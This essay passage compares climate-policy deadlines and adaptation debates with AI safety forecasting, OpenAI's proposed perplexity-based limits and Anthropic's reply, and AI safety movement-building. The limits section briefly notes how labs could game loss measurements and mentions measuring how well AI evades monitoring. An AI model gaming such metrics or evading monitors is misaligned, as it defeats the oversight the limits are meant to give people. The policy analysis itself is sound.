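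In the *New York Times* in September 2019, Wagner and Samaras called the 12-year deadline both wrong and right. They thought it was wrong because headline writers had dropped the words "about" and "around", and because the world won't end in 2030 if emissions stay high. They thought it was right because machines last a long time. The average car on the road was about 12 years old, one sold in 2020 might still be running in 2040, and some American coal plants from the 1950s were still producing electricity. A date about a decade away left time for large changes but was still close enough to focus attention.

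Their argument supports deadlines for decisions. If a car lasts 20 years, a country that wants no petrol cars on its roads in 2050 must sell the last one around 2030. This calculation doesn't assume a sudden climate threshold, and the date remains useful after a country misses it. Selling the last petrol car in 2035 would mean finishing five years late, in 2055. But a campaigner who has said that it will be too late after 2030 has no advice to give in 2031. Wagner and Samaras avoided this problem by writing that it will never be too late to reduce emissions.

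Allen suggested conveying urgency through the cost of cleaning up emissions instead of a date. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and Allen put the cost of removing it from the air at £150 to £500 a tonne, excluding storage. At £200 a tonne, each year of emissions leaves today's teenagers a clean-up bill of £8 trillion. The bill grows every year and has no deadline to miss, but it's hard to imagine campaigners using it as a slogan.

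The deadline did work as a slogan. Grist notes that both Greta Thunberg and the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez repeated it, and even Asayama and colleagues see the youth movement as evidence that the deadline increased the sense of urgency. One can't separate its effect from that of the IPCC report as a whole, or of Thunberg, whose strike began two months before the report came out. But in the experiment by Kohl and Stenhouse, people who read about a climate deadline became more supportive of political action. A deadline's benefits come before the date passes, and any loss of credibility should come mostly afterward.

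### One hundred months

On 1 August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a 100-month countdown. Its policy director, Andrew Simms, said climate change had "a missing ingredient of urgency" (Sample, 2008, *'100 months' to stop overheating*). A month later, the campaign's founders said the response had been immense and had included two Nobel Prize winners and many churches (The Guardian, 2008, *How are we going to save the world in 99 months?*).

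The reasoning was similar to that for a carbon budget. According to the campaign's explanation, part of which appears in No Right Turn's *Climate change* (2008), the foundation calculated when greenhouse gases would reach the highest concentration that would avoid potentially irreversible change, based on their current concentration and the growth rate of emissions. Sample reported a current level of about 430 parts per million and a ceiling of 450. The level would reach that ceiling in 100 months if it rose by 2.4 parts per million a year.

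The New Economics Foundation's *One Hundred Months* (2008), a technical note, predicted that in 100 months greenhouse gas concentrations would "begin to exceed" a point after which it was "no longer likely" that people could avert "potentially irreversible" change. The foundation's summary on the same page was simpler: "We have 100 months to save our climate." Halfway through, in October 2012, 50 politicians, think-tank representatives and campaigners signed an open letter that dropped most of the technical note's caution. According to Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012), they wrote that in 50 months people would have emitted enough to push the Earth past a critical threshold into uncontrollable climate change.

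Prime Economics' *With one year to go before the 100 months countdown ends*, an article in the campaign's own series, assured readers that the countdown was never like the one on a bomb in a Bond film and that everyone would still be here in 12 months. The countdown ended on 1 December 2016. The following week, *Deadline-ism* (Hulme, 2016) asked whether the world had averted disaster and how anyone would know. In January 2017, Simms conceded in *Crossing the Carbon Rubicon* (Simms, 2017) that nobody knows exactly at what point warming starts to feed on itself.

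Hulme's question now has a partial answer. Sample had reported the threshold as the point after which the world was no longer likely to avoid 2°C of warming. Two years after the clock stopped, the IPCC still described ways of staying below 2°C, and in most of them carbon dioxide emissions fell by about a quarter by 2030. Ten years after it stopped, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) still has a scenario with a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C. The deadline was therefore wrong about what was physically possible, but it looks better as a forecast of what governments would do, because UNEP expects current policies to lead to about 2.8°C by 2100.

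The foundation was right to raise the alarm in 2008, since emissions were growing and there was ample evidence for cutting them. Its mistake was to set a deadline precise to the month, when even in 2018 the IPCC's carbon budgets were uncertain by about ten years' worth of emissions in either direction.

### When warming passed 1.5°C

The world has no agreed moment at which it crosses the 1.5°C limit, so there was no obvious day on which people could look for a catastrophe and not find one. 2024 was the first calendar year above the limit, but the IPCC judges long-term warming by averages over about 20 years, which can confirm a crossing only years later. The Paris Agreement also did not specify which years count as pre-industrial or which temperature records to use. Hausfather found that the choice of records alone could shrink the 2018 carbon budget by as much as 162 billion tonnes, almost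 four years of emissions. Grist reported that two studies in 2025 concluded that the heat of 2024 was probably the start of a longer period above 1.5°C.

UN officials gradually acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C. In November 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists now considered a temporary overshoot inevitable (Guterres, 2025, *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy*). In September 2026, UNEP published a report on overshoot. The agency's head, Inger Andersen, said that 1.5°C "is still the goal" but that the world would now approach it from above (PBS, *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report*). In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics complained that the report said little about phasing out fossil fuels.

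UNEP's Emissions Gap Report followed on 21 October. The annual report compares the emissions countries have pledged with those that would meet the Paris goals. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the agency concluded that the chance to hold warming to 1.5°C without significant overshoot had "been lost". It now measures the gap against a scenario in which warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow that scenario, emissions would have to fall 18% below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% below by 2035. If countries carried out their current pledges in full, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

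The change of scenario made the gap look smaller. The executive summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, in carbon dioxide equivalent. Against the old scenario it would have been 25 billion, so the change removed 9 billion tonnes from the gap without any cut in emissions. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, warned that this was not a sign of progress, because the benchmark had got worse.

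Asayama and colleagues predicted in 2019 that overshoot would become a way to extend the deadline, as it now has. They expected governments to use it to avoid looking as if they had failed, but UNEP announced the failure in its main finding. Even with the extension, countries must cut emissions by 5.7% a year until 2035, compared with the 5.0% a year that the old path required from 2019. The new path also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is not sure that this is possible. At Allen's £200 a tonne, it would cost £64 trillion. The comparison with borrowing was therefore a good one, though the psychology behind it was thin.

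The new benchmark may not last long either. It assumes that stringent action starts from 2025, but that year was already over when UNEP published the report, and global emissions barely changed during it. UNEP warns that without such action this path will "also slip away". But it also says that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, which gives people a reason to act in any year, including after a missed deadline.

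UNEP regards the new scenario as consistent with the Paris Agreement, but the UN's own information centre for western Europe (UNRIC) reported in the headline of its article *Climate* (2026) that the 1.5°C goal was "no longer viable".

### Did missed deadlines cost trust?

Asayama and colleagues give no data for their claim that missed deadlines damage the credibility of climate science, and neither does Hulme in the 2023 column. The claim is still plausible, because Baron and Hershey found that people judge decisions by how they turn out, and a warning may look worse once its date has passed uneventfully.

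Critics of deadlines predict two reactions that would look quite different in a survey. People who decide the warning was false will trust climate scientists less, while people who believed it and now think it is too late may trust them as much as ever but still give up. The survey of young people that Hulme cites is evidence about despair. Nearly 60% of them were very or extremely worried about climate change and three-quarters found the future frightening, which would be surprising if they had stopped believing the warnings. The survey took place in 2021, nine years before the best-known deadline, so it can't show what happens after a deadline passes.

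The experiments come closer to showing whether people disengage after a deadline passes, but they don't settle the question. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of disengagement, but reading about a deadline, or a correction of one, is a weaker test than living through the date. The research on tornado warnings is also somewhat reassuring. But a tornado that misses is plainly a false alarm, while the climate deadlines passed in years of record heat, so most people had little reason to conclude in 2016 or 2024 that global warming wasn't real.

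Political events are poor evidence too. American concern about climate change fell after 2008, years before the 100-month countdown ended. Republicans cut back the Inflation Reduction Act a few months after the first year above 1.5°C, but no Republican had voted for the law.

In a proper test, researchers would question the same people before and after a deadline passes, record who had heard of it and believed it, and ask separately about their trust in scientists, their support for policy and whether they think action can still help. A national average could easily miss the effect, because the 100-month campaign probably reached only a small part of the public and because greater alarm in some people might hide cynicism in others. Researchers could also run a cheap experiment now by reminding a random half of a sample about the 100 months and then asking everyone how much they trust climate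 scientists. For the 12-year deadline, which far more people have heard of, researchers have until 2030 to do the first round of interviews. The countdown clock above New York's Union Square reaches zero earlier, on 22 July 2029.

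## Dates, thresholds and public campaigns in AI safety

AI safety advocates also name dates, mostly forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. A forecast becomes a deadline when somebody adds that acting afterwards will be too late. Many advocates believe this, because people who lost control of a very capable AI system might never regain it. That makes a deadline less artificial for AI than for the climate, where each tenth of a degree will still be worth avoiding in 2031. But nobody knows when people might lose control, or whether they will, so an advocate who names a year risks as much credibility as the New Economics Foundation did in 2008.

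### Six months from March 2023

In March 2023, soon after the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories wanted every lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. If the labs refused, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories gave no date or probability for a catastrophe.

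No leading lab announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company that July. The signatories had asked for time to prepare and hadn't predicted a disaster within the six months, so the absence of one didn't make the letter a false alarm. Nobody can know how well the labs would have used the time.

The threshold was the weaker part of the request. GPT-4 was the strongest publicly available model, and nobody had shown that danger began just above its level. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2025) observes that a movement built around a pause at that level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. The signatories did say that labs should build stronger systems only once they were confident of managing the risks. That condition doesn't go out of date, but they offered no test for it.

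### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It describes a company that fully automates programming and then reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, both within 2027. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and colleagues described the story as one of many possible futures, and said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending anything.

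The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median dates, by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. To illustrate the difference, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 50% over later years or never. The most likely year would be 2027 and the median would be the end of 2029, but there would be a 75% chance of no AGI by the end of 2027.

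In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 explaining this "to prevent misunderstandings". By then the scenario had been public for seven months under a title that named a single year. Newspapers had similarly reduced the IPCC's range of 2030 to 2052 to a single date, but Kokotajlo and colleagues chose their own title.

They have also publicly revised their dates several times, for slightly different milestones. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

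| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |
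| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

At the start of 2026, AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. The forecast for mid-2025 was a score of 85% on a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year of rapid change would have stretched from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

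Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then brought their median dates for an automated coder forward again, by about a year and a half, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because AI was learning to complete long programming tasks faster than they had expected. They shortened their timelines slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

The largest revision came in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of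 this had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

The forecasters' approach to dates is better than the 100-month countdown because they published probabilities, graded their own forecasts and revised them in both directions. They were less careful with their headlines. The November post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but it puts the probability of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at close to 50%, and all its dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing development.

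If the AI that Lifland and colleagues forecast has not arrived by the end of 2027, people should lose some confidence in the forecast, though many will probably go further and call it a failure. Suppose someone initially thinks Lifland and colleagues and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. If the forecasters put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 50%, the middle of their range, and the sceptic puts it at 2%, the forecasters' view still has a 34% chance of being right if the AI does not arrive by then (0.50 ÷ 1.48).

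### A few years left, or a few decades

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that he had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it the most. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months.

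In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical average of about 210, but that no very large jump had occurred. A few weeks later, OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. It has since softened that goal to a "tandem" of people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. A company can meet or drop its own target for commercial reasons, so a missed target wouldn't show that outside forecasters were wrong.

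Much of the new evidence from late 2026 concerns pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give the model text it has not seen. For each token (a word or part of a word), they record the probability p that the model had given to the token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

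Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that score, so this model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

OpenAI published its models' loss scores in November, using its own code as the test text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156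 a year, seven times as fast.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take roughly three years at the old rate and about five or six months at the new one.

The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that view, much of the steep rise is catch-up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers also noticed no such break in trend in broader indices of AI ability. As a hypothesis, they suggest that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

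METR's earlier estimate for Anthropic doesn't depend on OpenAI's losses, so it still supports the case for faster progress despite these doubts, but it doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that a runaway acceleration would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

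In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that many researchers had longer timelines than the AI company staff who expected automated AI research soon. Todd's scoring suggests that cautious forecasters, especially superforecasters, have underestimated the pace of progress so far. Still, a forecaster who is wrong about the next 18 months of test scores can be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate.

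Advocates could err in either direction. If they stake their reputation on 2027 and nothing happens, people may be less willing to listen to them in 2030, when the danger could be greater. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments that plan for the late 2040s will have prepared almost nothing. Suppose Lifland and colleagues see a 50% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, and a cautious forecaster sees none. Someone who thinks the cautious forecaster is four times as likely to be right should still put the overall chance at about 10% (0.2 × 0.5). By Palmer and Richardson's rule, a precaution is then worthwhile if it costs less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Better protection against the theft of AI models could easily pass that test. The industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want is harder to justify because it would cost far more and its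 effect is less certain.

### A limit measured in perplexity

A limit on AI's abilities avoids some of the problems with dates, because it takes effect whenever AI reaches it. If progress is slow, the limit applies late and imposes little burden before then. But it is hard to find something to measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to agree on common limits based on pretraining loss, expressed as perplexity, and other measurements. Developers would cross each limit only after meeting a concrete standard for improvement in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader political case for limits on superintelligence. *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to preserve human control but insists that companies must keep building smarter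 AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence.

An evolving limit doesn't restrain anyone until somebody sets a number and decides who may change it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called OpenAI's "evolving limits" a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because the proposal is based on a real measurement. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki doesn't name an adjudicator.

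Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his own company's losses and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The figures he gives for OpenAI's models, which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), make the point well:

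| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also warns that companies could change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. In a crude example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit, however capable it was. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new training method was a trick.

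The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, then advance very quickly once somebody lifted or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could add further rules to it. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and had asked for "other measurements" too, so he and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears. Kaplan would add measures of overall ability, how well AI can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

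The 1.5°C limit offers a useful comparison, although this is an interpretation and neither company relies on it. The limit gave governments a shared goal and let UNEP report each year how far their pledges fell short. Published loss curves could do something similar for AI companies. Perplexity is also available sooner, since a company can measure it as soon as it has trained a model, while the IPCC may need years to confirm that long-term warming has passed 1.5°C.

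Temperature is much closer to the harm than a language model's loss is. Warmer air and seas damage crops and reefs directly, and no government can lower the temperature reading by rewriting a test, as a lab could with loss. Scientists could also convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, but nobody has a formula that converts a loss of 0.70 into a probability of catastrophe. Labs test their models on different text, so the same loss at OpenAI and Anthropic would mean different things.

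Climate policy also shows the risk of moving a limit. When UNEP switched to an easier path, the emissions gap looked smaller without any cut in emissions. OpenAI's limits are meant to move, but only after developers show progress in understanding and monitoring AI. If developers write down what counts as enough progress before they reach a limit, outsiders can tell a justified increase from a missed target. If they wait until afterwards, they will probably keep raising the limit to match their models.

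### When to build a public movement

Companies may not keep to any limit unless someone pressures them. Until recently, most AI safety advocates preferred to persuade officials and researchers in private. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, credits this approach with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its law.

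Some advocates concluded that they needed a mass movement like the climate movement. Leicht thinks that building one would do more harm than good, partly because of the problem with the 2023 letter. People join a movement for a few simple demands and measure its success by them, so they feel betrayed when the demands change. AI safety specialists keep changing their demands as the technology changes. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether road deaths are falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies.

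Leicht also fears that organisers would undermine existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, after populist Republicans had taken up public opposition to it. Leicht argues that senators took this opposition seriously because it looked genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if AI safety funders had organised the callers. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one vote and a guess about how senators would otherwise have behaved.

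Public campaigns also risk being associated with extremists. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the public chat group of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had worried about this kind of association seven months earlier. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as separate, but Leicht doubts that AI safety groups with the same funders could maintain that separation.

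Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* draws almost the opposite lesson from the attack. It argues that AI safety specialists raised the alarm before they had built a coalition that could turn people's anger into politics, which left room for lobbyists, populists and violent individuals. Experts with good arguments but no voters behind them would have little to offer a politician. A pro-AI network of political funds says it has raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that have organised by then will shape the law.

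Supporters of an AI safety movement disagree about how to build it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a coalition against concentrated power, which organisers would build in person at town halls, unions and churches. But extinction came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, so a coalition broad enough to have influence might use it on data centres and child safety instead. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate groups can disagree about a great deal because they share one goal, to slow and reverse global heating. She wondered whether groups worried about AI could ever agree on a single goal.

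The right time to start a public campaign depends partly on AI timelines. British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807. Twenty years might be fast enough if AGI arrives in the late 2040s, but it would be far too slow on the timelines of Lifland and colleagues. Movements can grow much faster. Britain made net zero a legal duty ten months after Greta Thunberg's first school strike, but it already had a climate law it could tighten and expert advisers. AI safety has less existing law and expert advice to build on, so private policy work and public organising depend on each other more than either side of the dispute tends to acknowledge.

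As with the stockpile, advocates may be unable to build a movement once the emergency has begun. Leicht's best reply is that, unlike stored masks, a movement's members will act while they wait, and may act badly. He prefers narrow groups with concrete causes, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. That seems a sensible hedge for anyone who expects to have decades, but it is less adequate for anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since the protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

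## Why climate advocates resisted adaptation for so long

For about 15 years after 1992, many climate advocates discouraged talk of adaptation because they worried about moral hazard, meaning that preparing for climate change would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The worry was worth taking seriously in 1992, but advocates acted on it for years without testing it. When researchers eventually tested it, they found little support for it. People in AI safety have a similar worry about preparing society to live with dangerous AI.

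### From an ordinary option to a taboo

In the 1980s adaptation was a normal part of the policy debate. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith, 2010) traces the idea that adapting might be cheaper than cutting emissions to 1980, when the economist Thomas Schelling discussed it in a letter to the US National Academy of Sciences. A committee took up the question and concluded in 1983 that nobody could yet tell which would cost more.

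Al Gore, then a senator, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance* and thought it arrogant to assume that people could react in time. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2009 that many environmentalists had until recently treated even discussing adaptation as taboo. Critics compared this attitude to religious conservatives' dislike of sex education, since both groups feared that making risky behavior safer would encourage it.

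The politics of that year help explain Gore's hostility. American negotiators were keeping binding emission limits out of the UN climate convention, so anyone who wanted limits had reason to distrust anything that sounded like an alternative.

### A definition that worked against adaptation

The convention made adaptation harder to pay for. It defines climate change as change that people cause by altering the atmosphere, beyond natural variability, whereas the IPCC counts any change in climate, whatever the cause. The political scientist Pielke (2005) argued in *Misdefining ‘‘climate change’’* that the narrower definition created a bias against adaptation.

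Pielke asks students to imagine two worlds that warm by the same amount and suffer the same effects. Fossil fuels cause the warming in one, and a slightly brighter sun causes it in the other. In every class, someone says that the second world needs no new policy, and then another student points out that people on the coast need storm-proof houses and insurance in both. The convention's definition of climate change covers only the first world.

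The definition made adaptation harder to fund. Suppose a poor country wants to build a $10 million flood wall that would prevent $20 million of damage, a fifth of which scientists attribute to greenhouse gases. The wall is clearly worth building. But the Global Environment Facility, which managed the convention's money for the poorest countries, would pay only for the share of a project that matched the extra harm from climate change. It would offer $2 million, and the country would have to find the other $8 million. The country would also have to prove that the share was a fifth, which was expensive and often impossible. And anyone who counted only the $4 million of climate damage as a benefit would conclude that the wall was not worth building.

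According to an account Pielke quotes of the UN's 2004 climate conference in Buenos Aires, these rules made the fund for the least developed countries almost inaccessible in practice. He also found that a 1996 IPCC report discussed the costs and benefits of mitigation but only the costs of adaptation.

The rules would have held up adaptation even if every campaigner had been in favour of it. Pielke suggests that negotiators may have chosen the definition for practical reasons, because other international bodies already dealt with development and natural disasters. Donors also understandably objected to paying for the whole flood wall, since most of the floods it stopped would have happened without climate change.

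### The moral hazard argument

Advocates who wanted lower emissions thought they should avoid discussing adaptation because it competed with mitigation for money and attention. They also believed that talk of coping with climate change weakened people's will to cut emissions.

The premise that adaptation competes with emissions cuts for money is partly true. Rich countries have promised to help raise $300 billion a year by 2035 for climate action in developing countries, but they haven't said how much of it will go to adaptation. Adaptation got 26% of international climate finance in the decade to 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025). When the total is fixed, more money for sea walls means less for solar farms. But a city usually pays for its own flood defences out of a different budget, and some measures both protect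 people and cut emissions. The World Health Organization recommends six climate measures that it thinks could save 1.6 million lives a year, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). Three-quarters of those lives would be saved by making fossil fuel prices reflect the damage to people's health, which would also cut emissions.

Attention is also limited, as Oreskes and colleagues point out. In 2008 the *Los Angeles Times* described Pielke as believing that adapting to warming is cheaper and more effective than fighting it. Pielke rejected that description and said that one could strongly support both, but the reporter stood by it. Advocates were right to expect that some people would hear support for adaptation as a call to adapt instead of fighting warming.

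The other premise is based on moral hazard, an idea from insurance, where a driver may take less care because the insurer will pay for the damage. The comparison fits badly where adaptation is most needed. A sea wall in Bangladesh doesn't protect American motorists, so it gives them no selfish reason to burn more petrol. At most, it might make them feel less guilty. The argument works better for rich countries' own defences, but even there the evidence from other fields is mixed. Some researchers have found that drivers become less careful once they have to wear seat belts, while others have found no effect.

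Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) tested the idea directly on climate change in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* They showed people one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology. Each version presented the technology as a way to do one of three things: improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the other two, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment, about reducing the need for air conditioning in public buildings, did not repeat this result, so we can't safely conclude that talking about adaptation increases concern. But talking about adaptation did not reduce concern or support for mitigation in either experiment.

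Evans and colleagues had found more encouraging results in 2014. People who answered questions about ways to adapt to sea-level rise in their own area then said they were more willing to cut their own emissions, for instance by flying less, than people who hadn't answered those questions. This may be because thinking about a local sea wall makes the danger feel closer.

In a British experiment the same year, 800 people each read one of four texts, which covered either adaptation or mitigation and emphasised either personal or government action. On average, the choice of text made no difference to their belief in climate change or their support for cutting emissions. But among people who had been less worried to begin with, those who read about adaptation were more likely to believe in climate change and to support mitigation than those who read about mitigation. Because everyone read one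 of the texts, it is unclear whether the adaptation texts persuaded these people or the mitigation texts put them off, but neither explanation supports a taboo on discussing adaptation.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air, a different kind of protection, does seem to carry some moral hazard. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that learning about it can reduce support for mitigation policies. That makes some sense, since the prospect of undoing emissions makes them seem less serious, while a sea wall reminds people of the harm emissions cause.

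Moral hazard also exists within adaptation. When asked on a blog how high New Orleans should build its sea defences, Pielke said there was good reason not to make them as strong as possible, because stronger defences would encourage more people to build in a vulnerable place. Planners can address that problem with building rules while still discussing flood risk openly.

These experiments measure only how members of the public react to a short text, while Gore was worried about what governments would do over many years. Some influential people did present adaptation as a replacement for emission cuts. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg claimed in 2001 that cutting emissions radically would cost far more than adapting, and the former British chancellor Nigel Lawson made a similar claim in 2006. The taboo didn't stop either of them, and it may even have helped them by leaving opponents of emission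 cuts to explain to the public what adaptation meant.

### How much harm would justify silence?

Even if both premises were true, silence would be the right policy only if talking about adaptation lost more through weaker emission cuts than it gained through better protection. A simple example shows how large the loss would have to be. Suppose unchecked warming would cause 100 units of damage, mitigation would prevent 50 of them, and adaptation could prevent 40% of whatever damage is left. With mitigation alone, 50 units remain. If talk of adaptation weakens mitigation by a fraction w, the remaining damage is

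(50 + 50w) × 0.6 = 30 + 30w

This is more than 50 only if w is greater than two-thirds, so advocates should have kept quiet only if mentioning adaptation would have destroyed most of what mitigation could achieve. If adaptation can prevent only 10% of the remaining damage, the threshold falls to about 11%, and small experiments could easily miss an effect of that size. The example also leaves out the cost of adaptation and the possibility of changes too severe to adapt to, both of which count in favour of mitigation. The taboo therefore made most sense to people who expected adaptation to achieve very little.

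Advocates in 1992 had none of these experiments, and they could still hope that quick emissions cuts would make most adaptation unnecessary. That hope was hard to defend by 1995, when the IPCC concluded that some climate change was likely even under the most ambitious policies. From then on, advocates who discouraged adaptation were putting it off too long. The case for preparing was even stronger for the many measures that would have paid for themselves without any change in the climate.

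### How the taboo ended

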